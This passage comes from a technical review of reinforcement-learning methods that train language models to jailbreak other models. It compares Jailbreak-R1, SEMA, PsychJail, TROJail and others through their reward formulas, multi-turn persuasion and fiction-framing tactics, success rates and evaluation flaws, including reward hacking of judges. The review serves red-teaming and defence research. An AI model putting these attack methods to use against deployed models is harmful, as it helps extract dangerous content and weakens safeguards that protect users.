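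The penalty for a wrongly rejected prompt can be large. Suppose all six prompts in a group keep to the request, but the classifier rejects one. That prompt earns 0 while the others earn between 1 and 2, so its advantage is −1.94, compared with +1.16 for the most original prompt. If the classifier wrongly rejected 10% of such prompts, 47% of these groups would contain at least one mistake. Guo and colleagues do not report the classifier's accuracy.

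The harmful answers used for weakening may also make some tasks too easy. They answer questions from AdvBench, and 317 of the attacker's requests also come from AdvBench. If a request matches one of those questions, the weakened copy has already learned a harmful answer to it, so even a poor attack may earn a reward.

Finally, an attacker trained with one judge may learn to exploit that judge's mistakes. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, from NVIDIA, reports more of it in early experiments that used a single automatic detector as the judge. The malware detector looked only for patterns typical of computer code. One attack listed as a success had obtained an ordinary script for monitoring network traffic.

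### Test requests in the training pool

HarmBench supplied some of Jailbreak-R1's training requests and all of its test requests. Guo and colleagues describe no step to keep the two sets separate, and their figures suggest that the sets overlap.

They list 510 HarmBench requests and report removing 152 and keeping 397, but those two figures add up to 549. Depending on which figure is right, they either removed 152 and kept 358, or removed 113 and kept 397. The test appears to have used 200 of the requests, so at least 48 test requests must have stayed in the pool.

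This does not prove that the attacker trained on the test requests. The pool holds about 7,000 requests and the two reinforcement learning stages use about 6,000, so Guo and colleagues could have set those aside without mentioning it. But if they selected requests at random, at least 120 of the 200 test requests would probably have appeared in training.

Such an overlap might not help the attacker much. The attacker trains on each request only once during reinforcement learning, so it has little chance to memorise a winning prompt, though training on these requests could still make it better at related subjects.

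*PsychJail* tested Jailbreak-R1 and ten other methods on three sets of requests, which allows a rough check. It removed AdvBench's requests from its copy of StrongREJECT, and those of both AdvBench and HarmBench from its copy of JailbreakBench, so these two sets should share fewer requests with Jailbreak-R1's training data. The table gives averages over four targets, calculated from the published results.

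| Test requests | Jailbreak-R1 | Average of the ten other methods | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 56.4% | 60.4% | −4.0 points |
| StrongREJECT, filtered | 46.1% | 57.8% | −11.7 points |
| JailbreakBench, filtered | 52.0% | 60.8% | −8.8 points |

Relative to the other methods, Jailbreak-R1 did 5 to 8 points better on HarmBench than on the filtered sets. Leakage could produce this pattern, but so could differences between the sets. ArtPrompt, which is hand-crafted and has no trained attacker that could benefit from leakage, scored 22 points higher on HarmBench than on StrongREJECT. The evidence for leakage is therefore weak, and any benefit from it is probably too small to explain most of Jailbreak-R1's success.

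Guo and colleagues also do not name the judge that gave the rewards during training, so it may have been the HarmBench classifier that produced the final scores. If so, the attacker had about 30,000 attempts in which to learn what that classifier accepts.

*PsychJail* uses HarmBench's classifier for both training and testing. In training, the reward is the classifier's probability that an answer is harmful. In the tests, an attack counts as successful if that probability exceeds 0.9. This high threshold excludes doubtful cases, but not harmless answers that the classifier wrongly scores above 0.9, so the reported average success rate of 87.3% may be somewhat too high.

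### Learning from the attacker's own output

SEMA, the multi-turn attacker that Feng and colleagues published in February 2026, begins without any known jailbreaks. In its first stage, self-tuning, the base model writes ten attacks for each of 416 requests. A light constraint on the output format makes the model attempt the task instead of refusing. Feng and colleagues then fine-tune the same model on all of the roughly 4,160 results, without correcting them or removing the poor ones.

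Self-tuning makes a model attempt attacks more often. An untuned model may be able to write an attack but refuse almost every time. Self-tuning also teaches the model to format its messages so that the training program can read them. It cannot teach the model better attacks, because the model is imitating its own average work, and Feng and colleagues leave it to reinforcement learning to discover which attacks work.

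In Jailbreak-R1, the base model also wrote its own training examples, but it was shown a known jailbreak each time. SEMA doesn't show the model a jailbreak, and it should keep the advantage that Yang and colleagues found in self-written examples. SEMA's reinforcement learning also has no KL penalty, so the attacker isn't penalized for departing from the style of its first attempts.

Feng and colleagues tested the value of self-tuning with Llama 3.2 3B as the attacker. Without it, the model kept refusing to write attacks and learned nothing throughout training, whereas its reward rose steadily when self-tuning came first. This model therefore needed some preparation, but the preparation did not have to contain any successful jailbreaks.

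Reinforcement learning accounts for most of SEMA's success. A version that Feng and colleagues trained only to imitate successful attacks succeeded on 24.6% of HarmBench requests, averaged over three target models, compared with 75.0% for the full method.

### Teaching a repertoire without selecting successes

The cold start in *PsychJail* (August 2026) uses far more outside knowledge than SEMA's, but it too avoids teaching the attacker which attacks succeed. *PsychJail* used a teacher model with 405 billion weights and no safety restrictions, and gave it a list of 40 persuasion techniques from social psychology. The teacher held conversations with four open models. At each turn it analysed the last reply, chose a technique and wrote a message. The attacker, a model with 3 billion weights, learned from 5,686 of these conversations.

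The developers discarded conversations that broke the required format or named a technique not on the list. They did not check whether an attack had worked or how often the target had refused, because keeping only successful attacks would have favoured whatever happened to work for the teacher.

*PsychJail* keeps failed attempts, whereas in 2022 Perez and colleagues kept only the questions that had drawn offensive replies. Keeping only successes raises the success rate from the start but also narrows the range of attacks. *PsychJail* can keep failures partly because its reward includes separate points for correct formatting, so the attacker still learns something from an attempt that fails against the target.

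Removing the cold start reduced the average success rate against Qwen2.5-7B from 92.99% to 66.54%, by far the largest drop from removing any single component. The developers attribute the drop mainly to formatting errors. A conversation ends at the first badly formatted turn and receives no reward for success. If each turn had a 50% chance of being correctly formatted, only about 3% of five-turn conversations would be eligible for that reward. The result is therefore strong evidence that this attacker needed to learn its format first, but not that it needed examples to learn persuasion.

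The cold start seems to have limited what the attacker tried, even without a preference for successful attacks. The attacker was free to invent and name its own techniques during reinforcement learning, but in 9,663 turns of the final tests it never named one from outside the list. It used only 27 of the 40 listed techniques, and its successes relied on far fewer. The developers measured the entropy of successes across techniques at 1.08 to 1.78 bits, depending on the target, which is equivalent to about two to three and a half equally common techniques.

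The developers attribute the restricted vocabulary to the cold start. But the attacker's instructions also repeated the full list at every turn, so the cold-start examples may not be the only cause. The narrowing within the list is more likely due to reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever works.

Training and testing also overlap because the four models that talked with the teacher are the four targets in the tests. An attacker that practises only against Qwen2.5-7B during reinforcement learning has already imitated conversations with the other three. Its success against them, between 61% and 88% on average, does not fully measure how it would do against an unfamiliar model.

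### Starting without fine-tuning

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (April 2026), Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA skipped the cold start and applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3-8B, a model with ordinary safety training. They wanted an attacker that could pursue any goal described in words, including goals for which no good judge exists during training.

The attacker's instructions contained much of the necessary knowledge. For each of 15 training goals, such as making the target produce insults, a much larger model wrote specific examples of the goal, ways to disguise the request, and criteria for judging success. Combining the examples with the disguises produced 36,220 different sets of instructions. The attacker therefore only had to carry out the suggested approach, not think of one.

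It could start without imitation because, with these instructions, the untrained Qwen3-8B already succeeded in 33.89% of attempts at the training goals. At that rate, about 91% of groups of six would contain both successes and failures, so sparse reward was not much of a problem. The reward is also −0.2 for unreadable output, 0 for a properly written attack that fails and 1 for a success. A refusal by the attacker would normally count as unreadable output, so the reward favors attempting the task even when no attack in the group succeeds.

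Training raised the success rate on these goals to 85%. On six new goals, most of them about computer code, it rose much less, from 20.87% to 29.35%. The new goals were also judged differently, by separate detectors instead of written criteria. The smaller gain may mean that the attacker's skill carries over only partly, or that some of the 85% reflects attacks suited to the kind of criteria it trained on.

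Some failures came from the larger model rather than the attacker. For certain new goals, the larger model had changed the details so much that the attacker pursued something the detector did not check for, and both the trained and untrained versions scored zero. An attacker that relies on generated instructions depends on another model to state its task correctly, much as Jailbreak-R1 depends on GPT-4's labels.

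Comparing failed attempts with one another can also make reward less sparse, without examples or detailed instructions. *Learning to Inject* (2026) does this to train an attacker with 1.5 billion weights for prompt injection against AI agents. When two attempts both fail, a learned comparison still favours the one that came closer to succeeding. This attacker did about as well as Wen and colleagues' RL-Hammer (2025), which assumes much more access to the agent's environment and tasks and many more queries.

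Whether an attacker needs a cold start seems to depend heavily on the base model and the form of output. Without one, Llama 3.2 3B refused and learned nothing. Qwen2.5-3B, which *PsychJail*'s developers chose partly for its mild safety training, reached 66.54% without one, despite a demanding format. Qwen3-8B needed only detailed instructions to start learning, and Jailbreak-R1-Zero also learned to attack without imitation. No experiment has compared these ways of starting with the same base model, requests and target, so it remains uncertain which works best.

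### What "no external data" means

Feng and colleagues say SEMA learns without external data, and they count Jailbreak-R1's reliance on such data as a limitation. The first claim is correct under their narrow definition of external data, which covers attack strategies and synthetic examples collected in advance.

SEMA still relies heavily on outside resources. Its 416 training requests come from AdvBench. The attacker trains against Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-4.1-mini scores the answers. Feng and colleagues also wrote the attacker's instructions, which recommend reaching the forbidden answer indirectly.

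GPT-4.1-mini is the most important of these, because its scores define what the attacker learns to achieve. Feng and colleagues give it detailed written criteria and six worked examples. One example gives a harmless answer a risk score of 1 but mistakenly refers to the score as 9 in its explanation. The mistake probably does little harm, but it shows that people still supply part of the training signal, through guidance for the judge rather than examples for the attacker.

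The base model may also bring in outside knowledge of jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on a large amount of text before Feng and colleagues used it, and some of that text may have described jailbreaks. In one of their published examples, a SEMA attacker built from a Qwen model presents its request as research for a novel. Setting a harmful request inside fiction is among the best-known jailbreak tactics, so an attacker can produce familiar tactics without a collection of attacks to imitate. It may have learned this one through reinforcement learning or in earlier training.

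SEMA separates its training and evaluation judges more than *PsychJail* does. GPT-4.1-mini assigns the rewards during training, while HarmBench's classifier and GPT-4o-mini judge the main results. GPT-4.1-mini is also one of the test targets, but the attacker never attacks it during training.

The training and test requests are less well separated. Feng and colleagues trained on 80% of AdvBench but report results for the whole set, so four-fifths of the requests behind the headline rate of 80.1% also appeared in training. They state that the attacker generalises to the AdvBench requests they held back. HarmBench is a harder test because it is a different collection. The main results on the two sets can't be compared directly because they use different judges, but the tests on gpt-oss-20b apply the same judges to both. As scored by HarmBench's classifier, SEMA's success rate there was 57.7%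 on AdvBench and 39.0% on HarmBench. The rate for Crescendo, a multi-turn method that does not train an attacker, fell only from 40.2% to 35.2%. On this target, SEMA's lead over Crescendo was therefore 17.5 points on AdvBench but 3.8 points on HarmBench.

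## From single messages to whole conversations (2026)

Guo and colleagues trained Jailbreak-R1 on single exchanges, so its attacks are limited to one message. The attacker is never given the target's reply, and the judge scores only the answer to one prompt, so a harmless opening that set up a later request would get no reward. Each prompt also starts a new chat, so sending a target twenty of them does not produce a conversation.

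### What extra turns add and what they cost

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of multi-turn attacks, describes how early messages can set up a harmless-looking situation and lead the target to accept assumptions that a later request depends on. The last message may then be harmful only in light of the earlier ones, whereas many safety mechanisms work best when a harmful request appears openly in a single message. An attacker that reads the replies can also change course, for example by backing off after a refusal.

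However, conversations are much harder to search than single messages. Suppose the attacker chooses among ten possible messages at each turn, and the target among ten possible replies. There are only ten single messages to try, but 100,000 sequences of five messages. Including the four replies between them, there are 10⁹ possible conversations.

The reward also becomes harder to interpret. If the fifth answer is harmful, the fifth message may have caused it, or the second may have made it possible. If the attack fails, one bad message may have made four good ones ineffective.

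Attacks can also fail without any refusal through intent drift, where the conversation moves away from the original harmful request towards something harmless. Feng and colleagues give the example of a conversation that is meant to get help with breaking into a computer but ends as a discussion of the ethics of hacking. They consider drift more likely when each message depends on the last reply, because a mild deflection early on can lead later messages towards harmless topics.

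### Planning the conversation beforehand

SEMA avoids this dependence with an open-loop attack, in which the attacker writes the whole list of messages before the target has answered any of them. The training program then sends the messages in order, and the target answers each one with the earlier exchanges in its context. In the example above, the attacker has to search 100,000 lists instead of a billion conversations. Because each list is a single output, GRPO can compare lists as it compares single prompts, and it gives every message in a list the same advantage.

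In the reinforcement learning that follows self-tuning, the attacker's instructions ask for a final message that, read in context, calls for the same answer as the original request. Feng and colleagues run each list against Llama 3.1 8B and score only the last answer:

R = alignment × (risk + detail) / 2

Alignment measures how well the answer matches the original request, risk measures how dangerous the answer is, and detail measures how specific it is. All three run from 0 to 1. The attacker earns a further point if the program can read its list. The table applies the formula to three answers with made-up scores, and its last column leaves out alignment.

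| Last answer | Alignment | Risk | Detail | Reward | Reward without alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer to the original request | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Harmless answer on a related subject | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Harmful answer to an easier request | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Without the alignment term, a harmful answer to the wrong request gets as much reward as a real success, and a detailed but harmless answer gets more than half as much. Multiplying the reward by alignment brings both close to zero.

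Jailbreak-R1 also guards against drift, but its consistency rule checks the attacker's prompt, whereas SEMA checks the target's answer. No single SEMA message has to state the request, so SEMA's attacker can learn disguises that Jailbreak-R1's rule would penalise.

Feng and colleagues tested the reward with a smaller attacker, trained against Llama 3.2 3B. Removing alignment from the reward reduced the attacker's average success rate on AdvBench from 67.5% to 50.4%, even though the targets refused less often. When they rewarded the attacker only for avoiding refusals, it learned to ask harmless questions, which the targets never refused, and its success rate was zero.

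ActorAttack, which involves no training, can drift just as badly. It builds a conversation around people or things connected with the request. On gpt-oss-20b, 88.3% of its AdvBench attacks ended without a refusal phrase, but a language model judged only 6.5% to be successes.

### SEMA's results

The table compares SEMA's single-attempt success rates with those of some other attacks that Feng and colleagues ran. The averages cover Qwen2.5-3B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini. Jigsaw Puzzle uses a fixed script to split the request into pieces, Crescendo escalates gradually while referring to the target's replies, and X-Teaming uses several models to plan and revise a conversation.

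| Attack | Messages | AdvBench average | HarmBench average | HarmBench, GPT-4.1-mini only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA | Several | 80.1% | 75.0% | 79.8% |
| ADV-LLM | One | 46.2% | 55.1% | 29.6% |
| Crescendo | Several | 39.9% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Jigsaw Puzzle | Several | 39.4% | 37.5% | 62.3% |
| X-Teaming | Several | 36.0% | 37.3% | 44.7% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | One | 18.1% | 22.4% | 15.1% |
| ActorAttack | Several | 10.4% | 9.6% | 11.5% |

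The averages probably understate how well the attacks that adapt to replies work. Feng and colleagues ran these attacks against GPT-4.1-mini, or GPT-4o for X-Teaming, and then reused the resulting messages on the other targets. The Crescendo messages sent to Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B were therefore written in response to a different model's replies. Crescendo doesn't have this problem in the last column, where SEMA still leads it by 32 points. On gpt-oss-20b, however, the two attacks tied at 15.1% on HarmBench under the stricter of two judges.

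SEMA's lists also transfer between targets. Of the HarmBench attacks that worked on Llama 3.1 8B, 87.6% also worked on GPT-4.1-mini. That is only about 8 percentage points above SEMA's overall success rate on GPT-4.1-mini, so most of the transfer reflects how often SEMA succeeds on that model anyway.

### Reacting to the target's replies

An open-loop attacker cannot adjust if the target refuses its second message. A closed-loop attacker reads each reply before writing the next message, but it is harder to train because it has to learn from full conversations.

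Earlier trained attackers such as *MTSA* and Siren learned mainly from how harmful the reply was at each turn, so a harmless opening that made a later success possible scored badly. *TROJail* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2025), probably a renamed version of *RL-MTJail*, instead rewards the attacker based on the last answer in the conversation. A conversation lasts up to five turns and ends early if the judge finds a harmful answer.

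A single reward at the end gives the attacker little information about its earlier messages, so Xiong and colleagues looked for earlier signs of progress. When they inserted extra messages into existing conversations, moderately harmful ones improved the final result, while very harmful ones triggered refusals and made it much worse. They also found that the replies in successful attacks moved steadily closer in meaning to the original request, which did not happen in failed attacks. The judge's harm score was less informative because it jumped only at the last turn.

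TROJail turns these findings into a score for each message:

h = harm of the reply + (t / T) × similarity of the reply to the request

Here t is the turn number and T is the number of turns in the conversation. The harm term is zero if the target refuses. A similarity of 0.5 adds 0.1 at the first of five turns but 0.5 at the last, so the attacker gains more by approaching the subject late. For each message, training normalises these scores, sums them from that turn to the end, and combines the sum with the usual GRPO advantage for the final answer.

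Xiong and colleagues tested the attacker, built from Qwen2.5-3B, on four open models and three sets of requests. With three attempts per request, TROJail succeeded on an average of 86.23% of requests, compared with 81.43% for plain GRPO with only the final reward and 51.50% for Jailbreak-R1. Most of TROJail's lead over Jailbreak-R1 therefore does not depend on the extra scores. These scores added 12.4 points on Gemma 2 9B and 5.3 on Mistral 7B, but only 1.4 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.2 on Qwen2.5-7B. On Gemma, success rose from 65.39% to 75.50% with the harm score alone, 70.43% with the similarity score alone, and 77.75% with both.

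The 86.23% average comes from four attackers, each tested on the model it was trained against. On the other three models, each attacker's average success rate was between 55.86%, for the one trained against Mistral, and 84.55%, for the one trained against Gemma.

### PsychJail's early successes

The attacker in *PsychJail* also reads the replies and chooses a persuasion technique before it writes each message. Its reward is the highest value of s / t in the conversation, plus points for correct formatting, where s is the judge's probability that the answer at turn t is harmful.

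Dividing by t strongly favours early success. An answer with a probability of 0.95 earns 0.95 at the first turn, 0.475 at the second and 0.19 at the fifth. An answer with a probability of only 0.5 at the first turn therefore earns more than one with 0.95 at the second. *PsychJail*'s developers expected the attacker to keep using several turns, because a safety-trained target would refuse a direct opening request. In their tests, however, most successes came from the first message.

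| Target | Success by turn 1 | By turn 2 | By turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2% | 78.3% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.5% | 90.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64.3% | 79.9% | 81.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.2% | 91.0% | 93.6% |
| Average | 66.3% | 84.9% | 86.8% |

The second message added about 19 points and the third only 2. The reward favors early success, so this drop does not prove that later turns are useless. When the reward was not divided by t, the success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 92.99% to 90.35%, and successes came later in the conversation.

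The success rates of techniques also differed between targets. Storytelling succeeded 63% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B and 38% against Llama 3.1 8B, which was more vulnerable to logical argument, at 53%. These rates do not isolate the effect of a technique, because the attacker chose when to use each one and later turns dealt with requests on which the opening had failed.

PsychJail's overall rate of 87.29% is only 1.06 points above TROJail's. The figures *PsychJail* gives for TROJail and the other earlier methods, including Jailbreak-R1, match Xiong and colleagues' figures to two decimal places, so they probably come from the same tests. Those tests allowed three attempts per request, so the comparison is fair only if PsychJail's attacker also had three.

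### Dividing the credit

*PsychJail* gives every message in a conversation the same advantage. In *MJ*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) point out that this may credit a message for a harmful answer that came before it. Their method scores every reply and credits a message only with the rewards from its own turn onwards. The made-up example below compares two three-turn conversations about the same request.

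| Conversation | Rewards by turn | Credit for the whole conversation | Credit from each turn onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0.8, 0 | +1, +1, +1 | +1, +1, −1 |
| B | 0, 0, 0.6 | −1, −1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 |

Conversation A has the higher total, so whole-conversation credit reinforces its useless third message and discourages B's successful third message. Separate credit corrects both mistakes. A second version of the method normalises the immediate and future rewards separately before adding them.

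With up to five turns and three attempts, the two versions succeeded on 98.26% and 97.88% of requests, averaged over the same four targets and three sets of requests that Xiong and colleagues used. Park and colleagues list 86.58% for SEMA and 86.23% for TROJail. Better credit assignment may not explain the whole difference, because their main attacker is a newer and larger model than TROJail's. The SEMA figure comes from their own reproduction, which may be weaker than the original. It almost never succeeded on gpt-oss-20b, whereas Feng and colleagues reported a 39.0% success rate against that model on HarmBench.

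Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, provide cleaner evidence because they change only how TROJail assigns credit for the final answer. They delete messages from the beginning of a conversation and send the rest to the target in a new chat. If the shortened attack scores about the same as the original, the remaining messages can work without the deleted ones.

In training, Wei and colleagues gave the unnecessary early messages only 10% to 30% of the usual credit. ASR@3 rose in all nine combinations of target and test set, by 6.9 points on average. Removing the credit entirely helped in five combinations and hurt in four, which suggests that early messages still help the attacker find the later ones. They chose the percentage for each target on HarmBench, one of the three test sets, so the gains on that set may be slightly too high.

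### Do extra turns help?

TROJail's lead over Jailbreak-R1, 86.23% to 51.50%, may be due partly to its extra chances to succeed, and not only to Jailbreak-R1's single-turn limit. Three attempts can produce 15 answers for the judge to check with TROJail but only three with Jailbreak-R1, and one harmful answer is enough. Park and colleagues took their Jailbreak-R1 figures from TROJail's tests, so their comparison does not independently confirm the result.

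The counting rule makes a large difference for a single attacker too. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the first version of the attacker in *MJ* succeeded on about 98% of requests when any answer in three attempts could count, but on 71% when only the last answer of a single attempt counted. The stricter rule lowers the rate both by allowing fewer attempts and by excluding successes from earlier in the conversation.

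ADV-LLM provides some evidence that attacks don't need extra turns. It sends a single message, but averaged 55.1% on HarmBench, while the best earlier multi-turn attack that Feng and colleagues tested averaged 40.9%. Its lead came from its results on Qwen2.5-3B and on Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the model its developers had trained it against. On GPT-4.1-mini it fell behind Jigsaw Puzzle, Crescendo and X-Teaming, and on gpt-oss-20b it never succeeded on HarmBench. A trained single-turn attack can therefore beat untrained multi-turn ones on some targets, but the attacks differ in both training and number of messages, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of extra turns.

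Feng and colleagues came closer to a direct test by training versions of SEMA with limits of one, three, five, seven and ten turns. Against Qwen2.5-3B, success improved considerably as the limit rose to seven, then fell at ten. They suggest that the attacker, with only 3 billion weights, could not reliably write ten good messages. The total length of the attacks rose and fell with the success rate, so some of the benefit may come from writing more text rather than from spreading it over several turns. The method in *M2S* (2025) rewrites multi-turn attacks as single prompts, which would keep much of the text while removing the turns.

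The approaches can also be compared at similar numbers of messages. SEMA's two printed examples each use five. If that is typical, one SEMA attack uses about as many messages as five Jailbreak-R1 prompts. On GPT-4.1-mini, one SEMA attack succeeded on 79.8% of HarmBench requests, while five Jailbreak-R1 prompts succeeded on 54.3%. Five SEMA attacks, or about 25 messages, reached 96.8%, slightly more than Jailbreak-R1's 93.5% with fifty. The judge checked only the last answer of each SEMA attack, so Jailbreak-R1 had more chances to benefit from a judging error. This is good evidence that SEMA uses its messages more effectively, although the two attackers also differ in their base models and training.

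The deletion tests by Wei and colleagues suggest that many conversations are longer than necessary. Their averages imply that the last message alone was enough in 54% of successful two-turn attacks by X-Teaming and 64% of those by TROJail. Among 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming, about half the messages were enough on average. These figures describe attacks that had already been found, and an attacker might still need the early exchanges to discover the later messages.

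Some multi-turn attacks also succeed much less often when they can search less. Zhang and colleagues compared five untrained attacks, first with up to 50 exchanges with the target and then with at most ten. Against GPT-5, X-Teaming's success rate fell from 56.6% to 31.8%, while Crescendo's stayed at about 24%. Success rates depended on the judges too. The Foot-In-The-Door attack scored 86.8% on GPT-4o with its original judge but 17.6% when three judges had to agree.

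Under the tighter limit and with all three judges, Crescendo did best on three of four targets and X-Teaming did best on the fourth, GPT-5, where it reached 25.2%. Both write each message in response to the conversation so far, while the other three attacks plan their messages first. This suggests that adapting to the conversation helps untrained attacks. A trained attacker can do well without adapting, as SEMA did when it beat Crescendo on GPT-4.1-mini.

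Attacks still succeeded more often with more turns against models from 2026. Wei and colleagues ran X-Teaming for five turns on 159 HarmBench requests, then continued the failed attacks for five more. The table shows the success rates after the first five turns and after each of two ways of continuing. In the last column, the attack returns to the highest-scoring point in the failed conversation and keeps only the messages needed to reach that score again.

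| Target | After five turns | Continuing the full conversation | Continuing from the shortened conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 22.0% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 23.9% | 34.0% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 54.7% | 63.5% |

The extra turns worked better when less of the old conversation was visible, so a failed approach can interfere with a new one. However, neither way of continuing is a completely fresh attack, and a second five-turn attempt from the beginning might have gained as much.

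## Training against weakened or changing targets (2025 and 2026)

An attacker cannot learn what works from a target that refuses every attempt, however many messages it may send. Auto-RT and Jailbreak-R1 made successes more frequent by using weakened copies of the target, but an attack that works on a copy may fail on the original. Three other methods from 2025 and 2026 also alter the target during training. The propensity bound takes answers from a more willing version of the target, then adjusts the reward to account for how unlikely the original was to give them. Active Attacks starts with the original target and trains it to resist the attacks found so far. Curriculum of Models starts with a weakened target and strengthens it in steps until it is the original again.

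### The propensity bound

Chowdhury and colleagues at the non-profit research lab Transluce introduced the propensity bound in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (June 2025). In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, one of the researchers presented the bound as a way to get a smoother reward when a behaviour is too rare to reward directly. The team was looking for rare behaviours in general, not only jailbreaks. According to the summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, their attackers wrote realistic prompts for open models such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and these prompts could lead some models to encourage self-harm.

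The method relies on the fact that anyone with a model's weights can calculate how likely the model is to write a given text, without waiting for the model to write it. A more willing version of the target supplies harmful answers, and the original target's weights show how probable each answer was. Let P be the probability that the original gives a harmful answer to the attack prompt y. If all the willing version's answers are harmful, then

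log P ≥ E[ log p(z | y) − log q(z | y) ]

Here z is an answer from the willing version, p is its probability under the original, q is its probability under the willing version, and E is the average over such answers.

Suppose only two harmful answers exist. The original gives the first with probability 0.1% and the second with probability 0.01%, so P is 0.11%. The willing version gives each half the time. The two log ratios are ln(0.001/0.5), or −6.21, and ln(0.0001/0.5), or −8.52. Their average is −7.37, which corresponds to a probability of 0.063%, below the true 0.11%, as a lower bound must be. The bound would be exact if the willing version gave the first answer ten times as often as the second, as the original does. The best willing version therefore answers as the original does on the rare occasions when the original complies.

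With a success rate of 0.11%, 93% of groups of 64 direct attempts would contain no success. The bound still distinguishes between prompts. If a new wording doubles the original model's probability of giving each of the two answers, and the willing version's behavior doesn't change, the bound rises by ln 2, or 0.69, even though nearly every direct attempt still fails.

Real answers differ in how harmful they are, so the reward also includes the judge's score, S. Burzyński and colleagues, who compared the propensity bound with their own curriculum, give it as

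R = λ · S + log p(z | y) − log q(z | y)

In their version, S runs from −100 to 0, and λ sets its weight. A prompt that works only on the willing version gets little reward, because the original is very unlikely to give the same answer. Auto-RT's reward added the verdicts on the two targets without this correction.

The correction can be large, however, because it adds up over every token of the answer. If each token in a 500-token answer is 10% less likely under the original, the correction is 500 × ln 0.9, or about −53. With λ at 1.1, that equals a loss of 48 points in the judge's score. The two parts are therefore hard to balance. Burzyński and colleagues tried more than fifteen settings on one task, and only one produced an attacker with substantial success, on 19.9% of prompts. Another reached 0.8%, and the rest never succeeded.

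The setting that worked uses a later form of the reward, which Chowdhury and colleagues introduced in September 2025. It samples one answer from the willing version and one from the original, and uses the higher-scoring one. Once the attacker begins to succeed against the original, those successes count directly.

### Active Attacks

*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on repetition than on sparse reward. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues built on the generative flow network of Lee and colleagues, which samples prompts in proportion to their reward, and found that it still concentrated on a few easy subjects. In the paper's examples, three of the network's prompts are differently worded questions about how to find out where someone lives.

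Yun and colleagues first train the attacker against the original target. After a set number of steps, they fine-tune the target to refuse the successful prompts collected so far, so that the attacker no longer earns rewards for what it already knows. They then reset the attacker to its starting model and empty its store of past attempts so that it does not keep repeating old attacks. After five rounds, they train a final attacker to imitate the prompts from all the rounds. They call this an easy-to-hard curriculum because the target's most obvious weaknesses disappear first and the attacker has to look for less obvious ones.

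This doesn't help against a target that refuses everything at the start, because there would be no successful prompts to train the target on. It can even make reward sparser, since each new attacker begins untrained against a more resistant target. The experiments avoided this problem by using open models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, which resisted only about 40% of the test attacks before extra training.

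To compare methods, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned each target to refuse 1,024 prompts from one method, then attacked it with prompts from every method. The table gives averages over four targets.

| Source of the prompts the target learned to refuse | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 39.6% |
| Untrained attacker shown known harmful prompts | 52.3% |
| Attacker trained to imitate known harmful prompts | 55.8% |
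| Plain reinforcement learning | 81.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty reward | 82.9% |
| Generative flow network | 91.0% |
| Generative flow network with Active Attacks | 99.7% |

The test attacks include some from the method that supplied the training prompts, which improves the results in every row except the first. Testing the last two methods directly against each other avoids this problem. Of the prompts from Active Attacks, 31.28% succeeded against a target trained on the flow network's prompts. Only 0.07% of the flow network's prompts succeeded against a target trained on prompts from Active Attacks.

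The summary of *Active Attacks* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, describes this as an improvement from 0.07% to 31.28%, or more than 400-fold. But the two figures come from different attackers facing different targets, so they do not measure how much one attacker improved. The ratio is also fragile, because 0.07% is about one success in 1,400 prompts and a second success would halve the ratio. The 31.28% alone shows that the flow network had missed many weaknesses that Active Attacks found.

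Yun and colleagues used the prompts they found against a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights to train nine other models, the largest with 70 billion. All nine then resisted at least 97% of the test attacks, compared with 56% to 99.7% when trained on prompts from the flow network alone. The retraining added 78 minutes to a run of about 22.5 hours, or just under 6%.

A target can also resist attacks by refusing too much. Some of the example prompts from Active Attacks are yes-or-no moral questions that a useful chatbot should answer, such as whether a certain prejudice is wrong. Yun and colleagues found that one retrained model's scores changed little on six general tests, including arithmetic and factual knowledge, but those tests would not detect new refusals of harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

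### Curriculum of Models

Curriculum of Models (Burzyński et al., October 2026) starts with a target that refuses almost nothing and restores its original defences as the attacker improves. Active Attacks also strengthens the target, but for a different reason. It closes off known weaknesses so that the attacker looks for others.

Burzyński and colleagues first alter the target so that it rarely refuses. They can apply the alteration at any strength, and their standard curriculum uses six versions, at 100%, 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 0% (the original target). After each step, the program averages the judge's scores for the latest group of 64 prompts. If the average is at least 60 out of 100, training moves to the next version; otherwise it continues on the same one. Once training reaches the original target, it stays there for all remaining steps.

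The tasks are requests for help with making dangerous or illegal substances. The judge first checks that an answer is relevant and technically credible, then gives equal credit for each of six kinds of practical detail. This partial credit makes the reward less sparse, but only an answer with all six counts as a success in the final results. A separate check gives zero reward to prompts that contain part of the answer or ask for fiction, a common way to disguise such requests.

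The attacker was the open model Qwen3.5-9B, and the targets were two larger open models, Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Burzyński and colleagues tested Gemma with and without reasoning before its answer. They compared the curriculum with the propensity bound and with direct training, in which the attacker faces only the original target. Only direct training began with a warm start.

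### One task per attacker

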